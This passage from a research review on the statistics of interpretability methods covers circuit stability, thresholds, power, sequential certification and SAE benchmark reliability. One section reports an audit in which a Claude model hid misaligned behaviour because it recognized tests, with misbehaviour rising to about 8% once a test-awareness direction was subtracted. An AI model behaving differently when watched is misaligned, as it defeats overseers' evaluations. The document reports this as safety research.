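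The rate also depends on how finely the claims are divided. No pair of small circuits would disagree if the only possible claim were "a small part of the network does this", while almost every pair would if each list of edges counted as its own claim. Mahale published the conversion program and reports results at more than one level of detail, but one person still chose the categories, which need to match the decisions readers will make with the claim.

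Another problem is that a multiverse gives every specification equal weight, whether or not it works well. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of matched sizes in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters. They found that circuits from a common version of EAP recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits from ACDC, a slower method that removes edges one at a time, recovered 79–99%. Both methods are published and have defenders, but an analyst who had checked the accuracies would not weight them equally.

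### One mechanism or many?

Disagreement between circuits might be harmless if they were different descriptions of the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues make the best case for this. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to answer D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control mixture, and ran ACDC three times per model in each condition, producing 75 circuits.

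Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits only appear specialized, which they call "phantom specialization", and that the algorithm picks one of many equivalent sets of edges. Circuits for rarer words were larger, and each band's circuits included edges the others lacked. But those edges also helped with words from the other bands, and in the four larger models the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also made no reliable difference.

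To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of the networks used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed an advantage of less than one to three percentage points, depending on the model.

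Mahale replies that the IOI circuits don't behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts. Circuits with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would have matched on about 59.7%, so almost all of the agreement is expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. Average accuracy varied with circuit size from 51% to 95%, and a third of the circuits had just 10 edges. On this task accuracy usually means preferring the right one of two names, so 51% is practically guessing, and two circuits that guess will agree only by chance whatever their mechanism. The reply is stronger for accurate circuits, where kappa also stayed below 0.05. But kappa there depends on the few prompts that a circuit gets wrong, and those may be so close that any small change would flip the answer.

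Mahale had also registered a prediction that claims would differ more than behaviour, by at least 0.10. The pooled gap was 0.334, so the prediction passed, but Mahale reports that the gap was below 0.10 at six of the ten circuit sizes and negative at five of those six.

The two studies may both be right. Mahale changed the method, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method and threshold fixed for each model. When they tried neighbouring thresholds, circuit size changed by a factor of two or three, but the measure of how well circuits transferred between bands moved by at most 5.5 percentage points. Similar circuits from one good method may well be interchangeable, but circuits from a wide range of methods include many that barely work.

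If one circuit places a behaviour in the early layers and an equally good one places it in the late layers, neither supports a claim about where the behaviour happens, even if the two circuits are completely interchangeable. Interchangeability would support only a claim about what the circuits compute, and only if someone had separately established what they compute.

### When the evidence cannot settle it

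Disagreements can come from noise, which more prompts or a better estimator would reduce, or from non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well however much data the analyst collects. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

Part of the variation between circuits is noise. Wu and colleagues changed how the standard version of EAP adds up gradients as the input moves in steps from one prompt to another. The usual formula weights every step equally, while theirs weights each step by how far the activation moved. Circuits from different samples of prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, with comparable faithfulness.

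Part of this variation comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues also found circuits for individual prompts in GPT-2 small and compared them. On the task of matching verbs to subjects, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Two analysts who use different templates would report different circuits, and both could be correct. Averaging over templates hides this difference, so analysts who vary the prompts in a multiverse analysis should report results for each template separately.

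The clearest evidence of non-identifiability comes from an exhaustive study of small networks trained on logical functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study found many circuits that reproduced the network without error and several valid interpretations of each, and the number grew rapidly with network size.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a mask that selects edges in GPT-2 for the IOI task, then trained a second with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. The team also found a circuit of three edges, and still found good circuits after banning any one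 of the three.

These results show that a perfect score doesn't identify a unique circuit. They are weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit must therefore depend on the 96 edges it shares with the first, or on the absence of the edges that the search switched off. A search over 32,000 edges might also assemble a circuit that can do the task but that the intact model doesn't use. Running the same search on a network with random weights would show how easily this happens.

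Chen and colleagues also looked for different circuits on purpose, so their result is about which circuits exist and doesn't measure how often two analysts would disagree. It still affects how a claim should be worded, because a circuit that passes every test is sufficient but may not be the only one. More data can't remove this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons* instead recommends more targeted interventions, for which the rival explanations predict different results.

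### Fixing the list of settings

Mahale's protocol requires the analyst to declare every setting in advance, with a citation showing that someone competent would defend it, and to publish the program that turns results into claims. The regulator then only has to decide how much disagreement between settings to accept, not which setting is right. But the outcome still depends on which settings are listed. An analyst who wants a high modal share can include ten near-identical settings, and a critic can include obsolete ones.

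Two further rules would limit this. First, every specification should answer the same question, so an analyst who counts working out positions as part of the task should not pool zero ablation with patching from other inputs. Second, every specification should reach a minimum accuracy, fixed in advance, before its claim counts. The analyst would still report how many specifications failed under each setting, since a claim that rests on the 5% of settings that reach that minimum is fragile in another way.

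*CIRCUS* (2026) instead builds agreement into the method. It prunes one map of the effects between a model's features under many thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time. This adds only 5.5% overhead to the analysis. But because every version starts from the same map, the procedure doesn't test whether the surviving edges depend on earlier choices, such as the prompts. Keeping only unanimous edges would probably leave nothing across a multiverse as wide as Mahale's, where the median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

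Compute limits how many specifications slower methods can be tested on. The 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 each, so 15,840 circuits would take more than 150,000 GPU-hours. A random sample of specifications is enough, provided the analyst draws it before seeing any results. As with random seeds, 59 matching results in a row are enough to show at least 95% agreement, which here would take about 580 GPU-hours. A claim as unstable as the one in Mahale's study would usually fail within the first two or three specifications.

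## Setting thresholds and reaching a verdict

The criterion for the truth probe requires an accuracy of 0.80, and nothing so far explains why it isn't 0.60 or 0.95. A threshold can come from a null control, from the best simple alternative to the method, or from how much error the intended use can tolerate. These sources usually give different thresholds, and the choice among them can reverse the verdict.

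### Where a threshold can come from

Many studies test only whether a method does better than chance. This standard is low, partly because a large sample makes it easy to meet. If half of 400 statements are true, guessing gets 50% right, and a probe needs only 55% accuracy for a statistically significant result at the 5% level. With 10,000 statements, 51% is enough.

Chance is also often the wrong comparison. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sentiment probes did better than chance but no better than probes on random networks. A null control is a stricter test, but passing it is still only a minimum requirement. If the best of 20 partly random copies reaches 60% accuracy on a new topic, a truth probe with 65% accuracy would pass but be of little use.

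The best simple baseline is usually a harder test. The essay *downstream applications as validation of interpretability* asks researchers to beat methods that don't involve interpretability in a "fair fight", where everyone has the same access to the model and data. For example, a technique that makes a model more honest should do better than telling the model to be honest or fine-tuning it on the same honesty data.

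The essay's example shows how hard it is to find the best baseline. Its author helped develop SHIFT, a method for training a classifier to recognize people's professions from their biographies when gender and profession match perfectly in the labelled data. SHIFT finds the parts of the model related to gender and ablates them. Its developers compared it with the only reasonable alternative they could think of. The essay's author later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier works about as well. Researchers should therefore name the baselines in their plan, state what each may use, and ideally let a sceptic propose one.

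The third source is the intended use. Suppose 10% of a model's statements are false, and an editor checks the ones that the probe flags. If the probe is right about 80% of true statements and 80% of false ones, then out of 1,000 statements it flags 80 of the 100 false ones and 180 of the 900 true ones. The editor makes 260 checks and misses 20 false statements. If each miss costs as much as four checks, the total cost is 260 + 4 × 20 = 340 checks, compared with 400 for checking nothing. For a probe with accuracy a, the cost is

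100a + 900(1 − a) + 400(1 − a) = 1,300 − 1,200a

so the probe is worth using only if its accuracy is above 75%. If a miss costs as much as three checks, the threshold rises to about 82%.

Hullman proposes a general version of this calculation in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. This version compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do knowing only how common each state of the world is with how well they could do after also seeing the signal. The difference is the most that the signal could be worth. In the editor's case, someone who knows only that 10% of statements are false would check nothing, at a cost of 400. A probe that can't improve on that is useless for this decision, even if it is far better than chance on a test set where half of the statements are false.

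### A useful task as the bar

Some researchers want success on a useful task to be the main test of interpretability work. The fullest case for this is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025. The company's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations. The team came to think it had learned little from these scores, because nobody knew how a given amount of error would affect any practical use of an SAE. It learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on a few SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

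The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a real goal, and trying the simplest methods on it first. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

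Orgad and colleagues take a similar view. They grade research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well the evidence shows that the action helps.

*The Dead Salmons* shares much of this pragmatism, but argues that a test of usefulness also needs a null control and an uncertainty estimate. In the Sonnet example, subtracting a direction might have increased bad behaviour simply by disrupting the model, and Google DeepMind itself calls ruling out side effects a core difficulty. A null control that subtracts random directions of the same length would show how much disruption alone can do. The 8% also needs an uncertainty estimate, because if it came from 100 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

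Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that success on a proxy task doesn't show when it will carry over to other conditions. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports a claim only about the prompts tested. The change may not work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), and those activations may not be the model's mechanism for refusing.

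For exploratory projects, Google DeepMind accepts a proxy task chosen after the researcher has found something interesting. This is sensible for exploration, but success on such a task can't count as meeting a pre-specified criterion. A useful task is a good thing to measure, but the plan still needs the other parts of a criterion.

### Scoring the truth probe

On topic A, the truth probe labels 332 of 400 statements correctly, an accuracy of 0.83 (95% interval about 0.793 to 0.867). The estimate is above the threshold of 0.80, but the interval contains the threshold, so the verdict is inconclusive. On topic B, the probe labels 284 of 400 correctly, an accuracy of 0.71 (95% interval about 0.666 to 0.754). It fails because the whole interval is below the threshold.

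That one failure is enough to reject the general claim. More statements on topic A could change the verdict for that topic, but the general claim would still fail. If the threshold had been "better than chance", both topics would have passed easily and the researcher would have accepted the claim.

Other studies define their three verdicts differently. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of whether a file of written rules keeps coding agents within set boundaries, calls a hypothesis supported if the interval excludes zero effect in the predicted direction. The hypothesis is refuted if the interval lies inside an equivalence band, a range of effects fixed in advance as too small to matter, which for rates was ten percentage points. Any other result is inconclusive, and the study gives no verdict with fewer than 20 observations.

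This avoids treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, but it leaves two gaps. An interval from 1 to 5 percentage points excludes zero and also lies inside the band, so the plan must specify which verdict takes priority. A large effect in the wrong direction, like the reversal in the Gemma holonomy study, would count as inconclusive.

A small ambiguity in such a rule can change a result. One claim in *What Does a Harness Repair?* needed an effect below −0.05, and the interval ran from −0.048 to 0.063. Under the plan's general rule, a claim failed if its whole interval lay on the wrong side of the boundary, as this one did. But the plan also listed two specific ways to fail, and this interval fitted neither because it ran from inside the band around zero to beyond the band's upper edge. The study applied the general rule and reported four failures and five inconclusive results.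 The narrower reading would have given three failures and six inconclusive results. Researchers can check for such ambiguities before freezing a plan by drawing every possible position of the interval and assigning a verdict to each.

### How much data a pass requires

The chance that a test will pass a claim that is true is called its power. With 400 statements, the truth probe needs at least 335 correct answers to pass on a topic. The chance of each verdict depends on the probe's true accuracy:

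| True accuracy | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | under 1% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 3% | 95% | 2% |
| 0.83 | 37% | 63% | under 1% |
| 0.85 | 78% | 22% | under 1% |
| 0.87 | 97% | 3% | under 1% |

The true accuracy therefore has to be about 0.85 for an 80% chance of passing, which is a common target for power. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.83 meets the requirement, but its test would usually be inconclusive. That probe would need about 1,200 statements for an 80% chance of passing, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold.

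Accepting the general claim requires passing on both topics. If the true accuracy is 0.85 on each, the chance of passing both is only about 61%. Researchers should calculate this chance for the whole claim before collecting data, since a study that can't reach a verdict may not be worth running.

A study can have too few runs to reach one of its possible verdicts. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the rules file would have counted as control rather than advice if the agents had crossed a boundary in close to 0% of runs, within the ten-point band. The paper acknowledges that 15 runs per condition were too few to show this. Even 15 runs without a crossing are compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

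### Combining several criteria

A plan with several criteria needs a rule for combining them. If every criterion has to pass, a claim that violates one of them can be accepted only if the test of that criterion goes wrong. This makes the rule safe against false claims however many criteria there are, and no correction for the number of tests is necessary. The cost falls on true claims. If a true claim passes each of 27 independent criteria 95% of the time, it passes all of them with probability

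0.95²⁷ = 0.25

A true claim tested against 27 independent criteria would have to pass each one more than 99% of the time to pass them all at least 80% of the time. Real criteria usually overlap, so fewer true claims are rejected than this calculation implies, but a long list can still reject most of them.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* used a rule of this kind to test whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. It set 27 criteria for each of two hypotheses, and every criterion had to pass under two ways of scoring the responses, making 108 evaluations. Only 19 passed, so a more lenient rule would probably have rejected the claim too. One main measure was whether programs built from the same theory could be matched to each other. The scores were between 0.469 and 0.523, while the threshold was 0.80 and guessing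 would give 0.50.

Averaging rejects fewer true claims but can hide a serious failure. Suppose the truth probe had scored 0.95 on topic A and 0.71 on topic B. The average would be 0.83, with an interval of about 0.805 to 0.855, so the probe would pass even though it gets 29% of the statements on topic B wrong. Averaging is appropriate for a claim about average performance over a stated mixture of topics, but not for a claim that the probe works on each topic.

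A plan can also require a minimum number of passes. A true claim that passes each of 27 criteria 95% of the time will pass at least 24 of them 96% of the time. But this rule treats all criteria as interchangeable, so a claim could be accepted even if it fails the three that matter most. It is usually better to require only the few criteria essential to the claim and report the others as diagnostics, which help explain the verdict but can't change it.

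A rule that accepts a claim after a single success carries the opposite risk. If each of 27 independent tests has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 27 keeps that chance below 5%, but only if the analyst counts every test. A result that survives correction may still depend on the scoring method. In the study of theory formats, one result was significant after correction for 20 tests, but under the other scoring method the effect was about a tenth of the size and fell short of the required minimum. A researcher free to choose the scoring method after seeing the results could have reported that format matters.

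### Testing circuits against an ideal and against chance

An early attempt to turn claims about circuits into formal tests came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They defined an ideal circuit by three properties. It does the task as well as the whole model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary edges. Each property has its own test:

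- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after the analyst removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the analyst has added to it, which is presumably useless.

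They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two were in small networks compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (name the next variable in a code comment) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
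| Greater-than (name a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| IOI (name the right person) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass is weaker evidence here than it was for the truth probe. The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because there are too few data to reject it. For example, a circuit that did worse than the model on 14 of 20 prompts would pass the equivalence test, while one that did worse on 140 of 200 would fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a circuit that isn't ideal. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the share of prompts on which the circuit does worse to lie between 40% and 60% would prevent a circuit from passing for lack of data.

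Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test requires evidence, at the 5% significance level, that the circuit is more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. They drew 100 random circuits, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of them to pass. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges.

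The greater-than and IOI circuits therefore fail every ideal test but easily beat random circuits. Both results are informative, since a circuit can contain many of the right components along with some it doesn't need. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. Most claims about circuits fall between "better than random" and "ideal", and researchers have to state in the plan where their own claim falls.

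Shi and colleagues also tested whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits from trained models passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits could include any edges. The measure was also unreliable, because when they used patching, removing the greater-than or IOI circuit appeared to do more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros.

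### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

These rules all assume that the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, analysts often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. After an inconclusive result like the one for topic A, an analyst will be strongly tempted to add another 100 statements.

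Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a procedure that keeps the error rate valid however often the analyst looks. It works for any score between 0 and 1 that comes from intervening on a network. For patching, the score is the share of the model's normal behaviour that returns when the analyst copies some activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

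Scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1. The claim is about the average score over a stated set of prompts and interventions.

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true average at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain it. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among the sample sizes. The share for sample size n, and the distance b from the estimate to either end of the interval, are

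δₙ = 6(0.05) / (π²n²)

bₙ = √( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n )

The shares add up to exactly 5% over all sample sizes. Dividing the 5% this way makes the interval wider. With 400 observations, b is 0.142, compared with 0.068 for the same kind of interval at a fixed sample size.

A more efficient version uses imaginary bets. For every possible value of the average, a gambler starts with one unit and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval excludes every value for which the gambler reaches 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values and the interval shrinks much faster.

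The stopping rule uses a fixed threshold and budget. It returns "Certified" as soon as the lower end of the interval reaches the threshold, and "Not certified" if the budget runs out first. "Not certified" therefore covers both failures and inconclusive results. A plan could separate them by adding a "fail" verdict for when the upper end of the interval falls below the threshold.

Asiaee tested sets of 3 to 13 attention heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 samples. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The betting method certified every set at 0.90 within 118 samples. At 0.95, it needed 357 samples for the 13-head set, which had an average recovery of 0.972, and 1,545 for a seven-head set with an average of 0.959. The simpler method needed 1,875 samples to certify the 13-head set at 0.90 and could not certify it at 0.95 within the limit.

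Asiaee also tested smaller versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. The test swaps some hidden values for those from another image and checks whether the small and large networks still give the same answer. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version with half of the 512 hidden units agreed with the original 99% of the time and was certified at 0.90 after 64 samples. With a 50% chance, it agreed only 69% of the time, and no reduced network was certified. A threshold therefore needs to specify the severity of the intervention as well as a number such as 0.90.

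To test the error rates, Asiaee ran 500 simulations for each combination of settings, including one in which the analyst checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. In every case, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as the stated rate. This result applies to a single claim fixed in advance, so an analyst who scans many circuits and reports the best one still has to divide the error allowance among all the circuits scanned.

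The procedure can't ensure that the score measures the right thing. Capping the score at 1 hides overshooting, which Miller and colleagues found to be common when they tested faithfulness on the IOI task. Restoring activations is also a more lenient test than the equivalence test that the IOI circuit failed, because the rest of the network keeps running. Restoring three heads recovers 96% of the behaviour, which shows that they carry most of the information about the right name, but not that they can do the task on their own.

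## Checking that the test itself works

The truth probe failed on topic B with an accuracy of 71%, but the test might be at fault. Suppose 15% of topic B's statements were mislabeled, independently of the probe's mistakes. A probe that classified 80% of the statements correctly would then agree with the labels only 71% of the time, because 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71. A faulty test usually gives a plausible number like this one, so its errors can be mistaken for the probe's.

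Passes need the same scrutiny as failures. An analyst who checks the test only after a disappointing result will excuse some bad methods and never catch a false pass. The plan should therefore list these checks beside its rules for invalid runs, and the analyst should run them before looking at the main result.

### Positive controls of known strength

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to interpret a failed test. The study labelled each SAE feature with the next word most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common there as usual. All 16 null features failed this test. The study then ablated strongly associated features from four SAEs to see whether the language model became worse at predicting the labelled word specifically. Ablation supported 45% of the labels, compared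 with 0.5% for control features with similar activity. The other 55% may be wrong, or the test may miss real effects, for example when a second feature carries the same information. Ablating features already known to affect the prediction of a specific word would show how often the test misses a real effect.

A positive control is most useful when its effect is about as hard to detect as the effect being tested for. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a machine-learning method for finding patterns in nucleotide sequences, replaces the real labels with simulated ones that depend moderately on five known features, then checks whether the analysis finds them. If it does, finding nothing with the real labels is evidence against an effect of similar size. Finding a much stronger simulated effect would not support that conclusion.

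For the truth probe, the researcher could train a second probe on other statements from topic B. If the second probe reaches 90% accuracy, at most about 10% of the labels can be random errors. Correcting for that many would raise the original probe's accuracy only from about 71% to about 76%, so it would still fail. If the second probe also gets about 71%, the researcher can't tell from this test whether the original probe is at fault.

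A successful positive control doesn't show that the sample is large enough. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of models of emotion in audio, included physiological measurements with positive controls for each individual. The controls passed and the main analysis found no effect, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. A plan therefore needs a power calculation as well as a positive control.

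### Four steps for calibrating an instrument

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures that at first looked like findings, all from one research programme on how language models refuse requests. The paper recommends four steps.

The first check is to run the measurement on random cases and known positive cases. One metric scored how far a direction in activation space lies within a three-dimensional subspace of "moral" directions. At the position where the model OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, directions known to be moral scored 0.40–0.47, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score there can't show that a direction has no moral content, because known moral directions also score within the random range. Random directions score this high because activations at this position vary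 along only about 15 effective dimensions, which makes a random direction's typical overlap with the subspace about √(3/15), or 0.45.

The second step is to check whether the same intervention changes a different outcome. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between requests in a Llama model, refusal changed erratically. The same swap changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the intervention worked. The problem was that the model already refused 83–100% of the requests, which left little room for the refusal rate to rise.

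The third check is to calculate a study's power before running it. In the Llama refusal data, one ratio had a confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The power calculation showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would narrow the interval enough, so Reblitz-Richardson cancelled the larger run.

The fourth step is to find the layer at which the model settles its answer, and to measure before that point. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content to a request with the effect of removing it, using a score that is positive when adding has the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20. The interval for the difference excluded zero, so Llama's refusals, unlike OLMo's, seemed hard to undo.

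Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, but none at layer 16. Llama's answer was already fixed by then, so measuring there was too late to show what could change it. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and the gap between them shrank from 1.03 to 0.26. The two models had seemed to differ in kind mostly because Llama was measured too late.

The correction has its own weakness, because Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 after seeing the result at layer 16. A confirmatory study would set the rule for choosing the layer in advance and apply it to new requests. The evidence also comes from a single programme and includes only the failures that someone noticed. Nobody knows how many failures the four steps miss, or how often they reject a sound measurement.

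Another check failed because it had no upper limit. The separate contributions of a model's components should add up to about 1.0 times the total, but the original check only required at least 0.90, so an analysis that added up to 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10.

### Measuring the same features again

A score that changes when nothing relevant has changed can't support a fine comparison. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this:

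ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much a feature's score varies when the analyst measures it again. An ICC near 1 means scores vary mostly because the features differ, and an ICC near 0 means they vary mostly because repeated measurements of the same feature differ.

Automated explanation scores do badly on this measure, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found for SAEs on two language models. Three of the scores measure how well a language model can use a feature's explanation to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token (simulation), which passages activate it (detection) or whether marked tokens fit it (fuzzing). A fourth score, purity, measures whether passages that fit the explanation activate the feature more than others do. The team changed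 one part of the procedure at a time. These are the ICCs for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

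ICC values below 0.5 usually count as poor. A low ICC across text sources may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should respond differently to Wikipedia, but the choice of passages from a single source is arbitrary and should not change the scores much. When new passages were drawn, the top ten features by simulation, detection or purity score overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would. Picking the "most interpretable" features from one run by these scores is therefore largely random.

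van der Ben and colleagues also conclude that these scores are a poor basis for comparing SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. This is less damaging than it sounds, because comparisons between designs use averages over hundreds of features, where much of the noise from random draws should cancel. The source of the text is a more serious problem. It moved the average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71, so scores from papers that used different texts aren't comparable.

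The proposed check repeats the scoring with new draws and requires an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.5 and at least twice as much overlap between the top features as chance would give. The ICC can be low because the features are all about equally easy to explain, so failing the check shows that the score can't rank these features, but not why.

### Separating better cases from worse ones

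A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) describe a neuron that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit an explanation, and precision is the share of the fitting images that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

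| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall scores the explanation "animal" as highly as "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" or "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics for both flaws. They took the correct labels for a neuron and either deleted half of them at random, which makes the explanation too narrow, or doubled their number by adding incorrect ones, which makes it too broad. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in each test. Only five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve.

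Most of the other metrics failed because of rare concepts. If a neuron is active on ten of 100,000 passages, an explanation that also covers ten wrong passages is still 99.99% accurate. The choice of test inputs can also make a good metric less reliable. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of neurons on the full data, but for only 60% when half of the inputs were the ones that most activated the neuron.

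### Why two SAE benchmarks failed

SAEBench is a standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its metrics and found that two failed badly. The audit checked whether each metric's scores stay the same when the test is repeated, match the truth when it is known, and rise as an SAE's training progresses.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains probes for several related classes, such as professions. It removes the N features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the others'. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) is based on the SHIFT method for separating profession from gender. It removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of a profession probe's gender bias disappears.

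To measure noise, Chanin scored one SAE five times with different seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs with one score each must differ by about

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. To compare the metrics with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The correlations below are with the similarity between learned and true features.

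| | TPP, N = 10 | TPP, N = 500 | SCR, N = 10 | SCR, N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.025 | 0.345 | 0.174 | 0.351 |
| Smallest reliable difference | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.086 |
| Correlation with true quality | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of N = 10, TPP doesn't track true quality, and it can't distinguish two SAEs unless their scores differ by more than the score itself. TPP does better at N = 500, but its score at that setting fell as training went on. SCR's score also fell during training at N = 500, and at SCR's usual setting it fell for two of four SAEs. SCR also gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

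Chanin's advice to stop using both metrics seems right. A falling score isn't conclusive by itself, because an SAE could improve at reconstruction while its features become less useful, but the artificial data are also evidence against both metrics.

The most reliable metric was sae-probes, which tests on 113 datasets how well a few features can identify a concept. It can distinguish two SAEs that differ by only 0.008 on a score of 0.80. But it missed a severe defect that Chanin created by shuffling the directions in an SAE's decoder, so that each feature pointed somewhere unrelated to what activated it. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the automated explanation score at 0.790, because neither depends on the decoder. RAVEL, an editing test like the one with Paris and Tokyo, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, so it detected the fault even though it is unfit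 for ranking SAEs.

### Scoring explanations without reading them

A high score means little if a method that ignores the explanation can match it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The tests were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. Most of the activating examples were 17-token passages cut so that the feature's strongest response fell on the middle token. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples. The language models that had read the explanations scored 83.8%.

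The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on the non-activating examples were actually in random positions, the rule would score 88.0%, which isn't clearly better than the language models. But a rule that only counted the marks scored 96.9%, and the count doesn't depend on where the marks were.

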